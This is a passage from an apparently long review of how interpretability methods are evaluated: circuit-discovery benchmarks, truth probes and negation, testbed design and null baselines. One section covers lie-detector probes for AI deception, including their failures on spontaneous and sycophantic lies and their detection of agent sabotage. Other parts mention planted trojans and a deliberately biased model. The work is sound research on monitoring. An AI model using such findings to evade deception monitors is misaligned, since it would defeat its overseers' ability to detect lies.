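| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Replacing activations with averages instead of counterfactual values improved EAP's score on the known circuit from 0.73 to 0.78, but worsened its CMD in all eleven combinations of pretrained model and task. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because MIB's scoring uses counterfactual values, so a method that also uses them searches under the same conditions in which it is tested. CMD therefore favours methods that resemble its scoring procedure, which are not necessarily the ones that find the mechanism.

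Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, was the best method for GPT-2 and the worst for the known circuit. The team could run it on only a few examples, which may partly explain the difference. One small network with a simplified circuit is also weak evidence about eight-billion-parameter models, but it is the only part of the benchmark where anyone can check the proxies, and the methods rank differently there.

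Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness can rank circuits wrongly even when they are judged by behaviour. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work showing that changing the replacement activations can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### Finding the carried one

In the second track, a method must find where a model stores a variable of a proposed algorithm. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts. The table gives averages over Llama's layers. The continent variable comes from RAVEL, a set of prompts about city attributes.

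| Method | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 94 | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 86 | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 80 | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 65 | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Whole activation vector | 77 | 46 | 53 | 35 |

The methods rank in almost the same order on every variable. DAS always comes first, as expected, since only DAS uses the proposed algorithm to learn its directions. SAE features never beat ordinary neurons. The easiest variable would therefore have been enough for choosing between these methods, but not for deciding whether to trust DAS, because its accuracy falls from 94 to 54 percent across the variables.

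Even 54 percent probably overstates the method's success. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, whose ones digits produce a carry, and the researcher replaces the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is no carry. If the model uses a carry variable and the method has found it, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In half of the tests, the two sums differed in the carry but were otherwise similar, and on these DAS seemed to find the variable in the middle layers. But the carry in those pairs correlated perfectly with the tens digit of the answer. On randomly chosen pairs, which break this correlation, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure".

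The researchers suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly, as small recurrent networks store sequences. DAS was right to find nothing if the variable doesn't exist, but missed it if it is stored nonlinearly. On a network with a known mechanism, the researchers could have checked whether DAS had missed a variable.

One team in the 2025 competition extended DAS with nonlinear functions during training. The simpler version of their method raised accuracy for the continent variable in Llama from 75 to 84 percent, but it scored 53 percent for the carry variable, no better than DAS. The more flexible version has no carry result. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may learn a variable themselves rather than find it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had shown, and call for more controls.

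### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have tested transfer most often with truth probes, which try to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. With negation, a statement's truth is the XOR of two facts, whether its content is true and whether it contains "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true because its content, that Paris is in Australia, is false.

Early probes for truth had partial success. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these failed on negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Much of the gain was on other negated statements, so the opposites may have helped more by providing examples of "not" than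 by providing examples of truth in general. Transfer was also better in larger models. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that the activations contain two directions, one that tracks truth whatever the wording and one that reverses when the statement is negated.

Their proposal explains when a probe fails and when it reverses. The second direction acts like the stray XOR described earlier, which matches the label in the training data but has the opposite sign elsewhere. If truth has strength g along the general direction and r along the other, a simple probe trained only on plain statements gives true negated statements a score of g² − r². This score is negative when r is larger than g, so the probe reverses.

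In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the general direction explained about 10 percent of the truth-related variance and the other about 38 percent. If g² and r² are proportional to these figures, the score on negated statements has the wrong sign. The probe's AUROC on negated statements was indeed close to zero in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scored true ones below false ones. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions were about equally strong. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negated statements.

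The probe was almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. A researcher who validated it only on those statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one, although the early probe gives the opposite answer when a sentence contains "not".

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and hypothesises that whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, its test uses a weak standard, counting any AUROC above chance (0.5) as success.

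Models themselves also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), language models repeated the un-negated answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, such as giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. A probe that gives the wrong answer on a negated statement might therefore be reading the model correctly, because the label marks whether the statement is true, which isn't necessarily what the model has computed.

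*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with versions that had further training as assistants. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. The further training corrected the answers. Near-perfect probe accuracy on the base models therefore showed only that the information was available.

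### From negation to counting

Poulis and colleagues then varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement. At layer 25, the probe trained on single facts worked on negations and on conjunctions of two facts. It did poorly on statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Such a statement is false if the list has one German city, true if it has two and false if it has three, so no single threshold on the number of German cities separates the true statements from the false ones.

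When the list had two cities and the statement said both were in the same country, the model could treat the statement as a conjunction. A probe trained on those statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained a fair amount of linearly readable information that the first probe missed. Arithmetic was even harder. Probes did well on equations with one operation, but a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

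Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the failures may come from the models rather than the probes. Their harder statements are longer, and they probed only the last token. They also found that when the model was asked whether a simple fact was correct, the truth direction in early and middle layers was almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statement.

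### From simple facts to realistic lies

Researchers who want to detect deception often train probes on simple true and false statements, or on responses that a model gave when told to lie. The results on more realistic data are mixed:

- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user expected a false answer. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.
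- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on simple facts and tested on ten deception datasets. Changing the subject and structure of the training facts, for example from plain statements to if-else constructions, explained only 2.5 percent of the variance in performance.
- In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but did little better than chance on most spontaneous ones.
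- Liars' Bench, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it, includes a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies there.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cause. They tested eight earlier probes on responses from three language models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character. In the original data, the instruction alone had been enough to predict which answers were false.

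They then built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the third, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

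All eight probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. So at least in these cases, the failures came from correlations in the simple data, not from the probes' linear form. A more complicated probe trained on the same data could easily have learned the same shortcuts.

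Large, varied training data may also help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on 28 families of falsehoods could detect sabotage by AI agents.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also finds that the similarity between two datasets' probe directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset works on the other. This can help explain past failures, but it requires training a probe on the new dataset, and anyone with the labels to do that could test the old probe directly.

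### When nonlinear probes fail as well

A linear probe may score poorly because the model stores the concept nonlinearly. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) checked for this by training both a linear probe and a small MLP on 17 concepts in three language models. The benchmark is designed mainly to compare methods of pooling, which combines the activations of all the tokens in a passage into one vector. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long.

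On the hardest concepts, including causation, contrast and hedging, both probes were close to chance. The MLP did worse than the linear probe, by between 0.008 and 0.18 AUROC, because it overfitted. Its clear advantages were mostly on concepts of middling difficulty, such as toxicity, deference and the sentiment of film reviews. (The paper also lists two of the hard concepts, legal formality and the density of negations, among those on which the MLP did better, which contradicts its own account of them.)

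A nonlinear encoding that this MLP could use therefore doesn't explain why these concepts were hard. Agarwal concludes that the models represent them poorly, but pooling may instead have destroyed the signal. For instance, Agarwal made negative examples of causation by removing or replacing the words that mark it in the same passage. One "because" among 400 tokens contributes very little to an average, however clearly the model represents it at that position. The MLP's failure is also weak evidence that the information was absent, because it had only 1,400 training passages and an MLP probe had already missed the onion code in the networks of Csordás and colleagues.

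PoolBench also shows how easy concepts can hide differences between methods. On six concepts, including academic tone and computer code, every pooling method exceeded 0.90. The best method averaged 0.780 over all the concepts, and the common method of using only the last token averaged 0.764. On the concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113.

### When a concept becomes readable

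These tests probe one fixed point in the text, but a model that reasons in writing can compute intermediate results at different times. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked these results in nested expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)", with up to 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small model that writes out its steps, got every step right in 98 percent of the expressions. When it had to answer immediately, its final answer was right only 59 percent of the time.

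Besides training probes, they measured manifold capacity, which depends on how few dimensions are enough to separate two classes. Project the activations onto a random subspace, and let N* be the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the cases where an operation's result is true from those where it is false. The capacity is

α = 2 / N*

A high capacity means that the classes are easy to separate. Calculating it doesn't involve training a classifier.

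For each operation, capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the result for the next operation up. A linear probe could still read the result with over 90 percent accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, even though the activations no longer separated it so clearly.

Chun and colleagues tested whether the second rise occurred only because the model was about to write the earlier result again. They prevented the model from restating the earlier results when it combined them, and capacity still rose. The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide from a description whether an applicant met a set of criteria.

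Chun and colleagues interpret high capacity as a sign that information is ready for use, and high probe accuracy as a sign only that the model has kept it. The timing fits this interpretation, but they did not alter the activations at the peaks to see whether the next result changed. The probe may also stay accurate for so long simply because the model has by then written the result into the text and can attend to it. Either way, probe accuracy alone would not have shown when the model was using a result.

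## How to build a testbed with a known mechanism and realistic difficulty

Failures like that on the carried 1 are hard to interpret unless researchers build a network whose mechanism they know. Barez and colleagues say the field still needs shared benchmarks with known circuits. But the steps that make the mechanism certain also tend to make the network less like the ones people want to understand.

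### Certainty against realism

| How researchers get the model | Example | What they know | How it differs from an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a program into weights | Tracr | Every step and every weight | Training would almost never find these weights |
| Train a network towards a chosen circuit | InterpBench | Which components carry each variable, as far as interventions have tested | Small, with one task and a concentrated mechanism |
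| Fine-tune a pretrained model on a rule | Pando | The rule, but not the components that follow it | Narrow training may have damaged it |
| Take a pretrained model as it is | Most of MIB | Only how it behaves | Not at all |

Researchers working at each end of this table see problems with the other end. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so it trains its circuit finder on an extended version of InterpBench. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained models.

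The same trade-off can appear inside a single network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a deliberate link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four of the triggers were patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face, and they worked on 92 to 98 percent of test images. Another four were objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which is closer to how a network learns an unintended association in practice. These worked only 31 to 43 percent of the time. A method that does not flag the fork in a photograph may be right, because the fork often did not trigger the wrong answer.

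### Four rules for three bits

A graded testbed also needs tasks that become harder in a controlled way. We can train a separate network on each of four rules that take three bits, a, b and c, with all eight combinations equally likely. The table gives the accuracy of three simple baselines and the share of the variance that a weighted sum explains.

| Rule | Always give the commoner answer | Logistic regression | Best linear rule | Variance explained |
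|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a AND b | 75% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| a XOR b | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| a XOR b if c, otherwise a | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 25% |

The best linear rules for the first three are "a > 0.5", "a + b > 1.5" and a OR b.

To find the limit for the last rule, split the inputs by c. Once c is fixed, its weight only shifts the threshold, so any linear rule in three bits becomes a linear rule in a and b. When c is 0, the target is simply a, and a linear rule can get everything right. When c is 1, the target is XOR, and it can get at most 75 percent. The two halves are equally common, so the limit is

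(100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%

The rule "2a + b + c ≥ 2" reaches this limit. It reduces to a when c is 0 and to a OR b when c is 1, and it is wrong only when all three bits are 1.

Logistic regression does worse because it fits probabilities instead of maximising the number of correct answers. On XOR it gives every bit a weight of zero and predicts a probability of one half for every input. On the last rule it gives weight only to a. Two people could report linear baselines of 50 and 75 percent for the same XOR task and both be correct, so anyone building a testbed should specify how they fit the baseline.

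Judged by the best linear rule, the last task looks easier than plain XOR, although it contains an XOR and a further condition for when to use it. The linear rule scores well because half the inputs don't need the XOR. If c is 1 in a proportion p of inputs, the best linear accuracy is

1 − p/4

With p = 0.04, the best linear rule reaches 99 percent accuracy, even though the task's rule has not changed. A network that learned only the linear rule would pass a 95 percent accuracy check whenever p is below 0.2. Pando uses such a check, but its balanced trees make conditions this rare unlikely. Reporting accuracy separately for inputs with c = 1, where no linear rule exceeds 75 percent, would reveal the problem.

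### A procedure

The same example shows what each step of the design has to settle.

1. Choose the causal variables. Write the rule as a series of steps with named intermediate values, and look for other series that give the same answers. For the last rule, a network could compute d = a XOR b and then let c choose between d and a. It could also compute m = b AND c and then output a XOR m. The two are different mechanisms with identical truth tables.

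2. Vary the composition and nothing else. Give every network the same inputs with the bits equally visible, and change only the labels. XAI-TRIS shows what happens otherwise, since its harder tasks also had brighter shapes. The four rules above aren't perfectly matched either, because they use one, two, two and three bits, and AND is true only a quarter of the time. A majority vote of the three bits is a better partner for the last rule. Both use all three bits and are true half the time, but the vote is linearly separable.

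3. Add examples that rule out the shortcut. Some trojans planted by Casper and colleagues needed both a trigger and a particular kind of object. A green star turned a wallet into an orangutan but was supposed to do nothing to other things. For every such image, the team therefore put the star on something that wasn't a wallet and kept the correct label. Without those images, the network could have learned to respond to the star alone.

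4. Verify the mechanism by intervention. Take a base input with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, for which the answer is 1, and a source input with a = 0, b = 1, c = 1. Copy the activations that should hold the intermediate value from the source to the base. That value is 1 on the source whether it is d or m. If the network uses d, the answer stays at 1, because c = 0 makes the network ignore d. If it uses m, the answer becomes 1 XOR 1 = 0. For a circuit, replace signals connection by connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that keeping all the outgoing connections of each chosen component can flatter a circuit, since its components may then use connections that the method never identified.

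5. Measure the baselines: a linear model, a solver that sees only inputs and outputs, and one or more null baselines.

6. Check naturalness at every level of difficulty. Wang and colleagues had to change their training settings for 13 of Pando's 20 deepest rules but for none of the 20 simplest, so a harder rule can also mean a more heavily altered model.

7. Train several networks per rule from different random seeds, and report how many of them failed the checks.

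8. Report how the methods rank at each level, not just their average over all levels. It also helps to rank them separately on two halves of the networks at the same level. If those two rankings disagree, a low correlation between levels is no evidence that difficulty changed anything.

Testbed designers usually pay too little attention to how well a solver can do without access to the network. With only three bits, eight different examples reveal the whole truth table, so nobody needs to look inside the network. If a, b and c are instead three of ten yes-or-no fields, there are 360 possible rules of the last type (10 choices for a, times 36 pairs for b and c, which are interchangeable). Even if the solver knows the type of rule, ten random examples leave an average of about 1.5 wrong rules that fit them all. Twenty examples leave about 0.05, so an interpretability tool then has almost nothing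 to add. A designer can do this calculation before training anything.

### Null baselines and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in parts of its brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Attribution methods, probes, SAEs and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

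The paper's remedy starts with a hypothesis test. Run the method on the trained network to get a score T, then run it in the same way on B randomised versions of the network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test doesn't have to be expensive.

Three experiments with probes show how much the choice of baseline matters. On BERT, an early language model from Google, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. On Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45 percent of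 the variance from the token vectors alone, before the first layer, and about 38 percent after the vectors went through random layers. The trained layers did better than that by the end, so the model does seem to compute something about location, but considerably less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

Testbeds with few inputs need this check most. In the three-bit example, a random layer of a few dozen ReLU units will almost always give the eight inputs linearly independent activations, so a linear probe on that layer can read all four rules perfectly, including XOR. A perfect probe for XOR on the trained network therefore wouldn't be evidence that training had made XOR linearly readable.

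*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a fully random network a low bar, and lists other nulls for different questions, such as partly trained networks and networks with a single randomised block. (A test at the 5 percent level still lets through up to one random network in twenty, so the paper goes too far when it says that no dead salmons can remain after a test against fully random networks.) In a graded testbed, the network trained on "a" is a better null for the one trained on "a XOR b", because it has seen the same inputs and had as much training. If a method finds an XOR in both, the finding has nothing to do with the rule the network was trained on.

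A method can pass such a test without having found the only explanation. The paper gives a minimal example in which an input bit X is copied to two components, A and B, and the output is A OR B. If B is set to zero, the network still gives the right answer because A is enough, and vice versa. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because {A} and {B} are the same size and symmetric.

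Interventions on single components can distinguish the three circuits. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, for example, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the result of every such intervention. The explanation is now identifiable, which means that the evidence singles out one candidate. Better measurements of faithfulness could not have done this, because all three circuits already had a perfect score. A testbed should therefore either count all three as correct when it scores methods on faithfulness alone, or include interventions that tell them apart.

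### Graded testbeds that already exist

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, built a graded series around SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model receives a description of a table and a request such as "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest", and has to write the query. There are five levels:

| Level | What the query has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Select columns from a table |
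| 2 | Also sort the results |
| 3 | Also count, add up or average, and group |
| 4 | Also filter the rows by a condition |
| 5 | Also join two tables |

In the basic version of the first three levels, the request uses the exact names in the table. In the synonym version, which covers all five levels, the request may use "earnings" where the table has "salary". The team fine-tuned three pretrained models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters, which gave 20 trained models.

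The team found a shortcut at the first level by changing names in either the request or the table description. The smallest model took the table's name from the description but copied the column names from the request, which works only because the column names in the two always match. For the rest of their analysis, the team used the synonym version, which removes this shortcut.

They then compared two ways of finding circuits, one based on EAP and one on SAEs. Their measure was how much accuracy remains after setting everything outside the circuit to zero. For the smallest model trained on level 3, the results were:

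| Test queries | EAP circuit | SAE circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| Level 3 | 78.3% | 87.7% |

The ranking of the two methods reversed between the easy and harder queries. This is only one model, though, and the circuits differ in size. The EAP circuits kept 18 or 19 of the model's 32 attention heads, while the SAE circuits kept 10 heads and some or all of the first layer's MLP neurons. EAP also worked much less well on the two larger models, where the heads it selected preserved only 5 to 10 percent of the accuracy. The team had to keep whole layers instead, and on the middle-sized model they needed 14 of the 24 layers to reach 72 percent.

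TinySQL has no planted circuit, so we can't tell from these figures which method found the right components. Harrasse and colleagues treat the EAP circuits as the reference and report that the SAE circuits overlap with them consistently more than random ones do. But they also report a first-layer overlap of 70 percent for the SAE circuit and 75 percent for random ones in the model trained on level 3 and tested on level 1. EAP is also a doubtful reference because it came last on InterpBench, where the circuits are known.

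The levels also differ in more than composition. The average query grows from 13 tokens at level 1 to 42 at level 3. The fine-tuned models lost more of their general ability at higher levels, and the team relaxed its criterion for keeping a connection at level 3. TinySQL is therefore more useful for finding out where methods start to perform poorly than for explaining why they do.

Sheng and Fu control the surface form of their tasks more tightly. Their testbed of Lean proofs has four single-rule tasks and five that combine rules, and they trained three networks from different seeds at each of five levels of sparsity. A program changes the names and adds irrelevant premises while the rules stay fixed, so a difference between the circuits for a combined proof and those for its parts is unlikely to come from the wording. But they too know only the rules of the task, not how their networks apply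 them.

Pretrained models, the most natural kind, allow a similar design, but their mechanisms are even less certain. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks for three pretrained models, so they could compare variants that differ only in complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about a box. One circuit's faithfulness on this task fell from 0.93 on questions about the first object in the list to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

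Models can evidently use different mechanisms within the same task, and a good faithfulness score can hide this. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems and box questions in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits for each task alone. Yet the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all the connections in the joint circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it probably contained two mechanisms side by side. Researchers building a testbed on pretrained models should test each variant of a task separately before treating the task as one level of difficulty.

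### Does planting a mechanism make it unnatural?

A network forced to contain a planted mechanism may not be representative of networks that learn on their own. The logit lens results on Pando's retrained models and the activation oracle results on more realistically trained quirks give this objection some support.

Some of the damage is avoidable. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from:

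new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · trained weights

They tried this on a medical model they had trained to let a patient's age bias its recommendations. The bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as before, and it became too weak for their purposes only at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original's. They warn that designers could optimise such measures of realism without making the models more realistic. Mixing weights could also break a mechanism with several steps, so a designer who plants an XOR would have to repeat the interventions after mixing.

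The remaining unnaturalness is a serious problem for absolute scores, because a method that finds 90 percent of planted rules may find far fewer natural ones. It matters less for testing whether the ranking of interpretability methods changes between AND and XOR, provided both sets of networks are equally unnatural. A designer can check how much it affects the ranking by planting the same rule with two or three training methods. If the ranking changes as much with the training method as with the rule, the testbed can't be used to draw conclusions about difficulty.

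### When the network solves the rule another way

The other worry is that the network follows the rule but not by the intended steps, so the testbed scores correct explanations as wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how many different explanations can fit even a tiny network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, tested every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways.

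They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave exactly the results that either algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as two. The test for circuits was also lenient. Much like the test that could not distinguish {A} from {B}, it checked only whether a circuit gives the right answers with everything else removed. But the perfect score for both algorithms is a real problem, since interventions are supposed to show which algorithm the network uses.

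Two design changes can reduce the number of explanations that fit a network, though neither guarantees a unique one. The first is to decide before training where each variable should be, as InterpBench does, and test only that place. Méloux and colleagues instead searched all the groups of neurons for one that fitted, which makes a match much easier to find. The second is to train the network on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but adding more gates made no clear difference.

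Whether a network follows its designer's intended steps matters only when testing methods that claim to find a variable or a circuit inside it. Suppose a network gets all eight inputs right on "a XOR b if c, otherwise a". However it does this, changing b always changes its answer when c is 1 and never when c is 0. We can use that fact to score, with complete confidence, an attribution method that claims to predict the effect of changing a bit, or an agent that has to write down the rule. For methods that claim to find something inside the network, the designer's plan is a hypothesis. A method that contradicts the plan should lose marks only if the network behaves as the plan predicts under interventions where the two explanations disagree.
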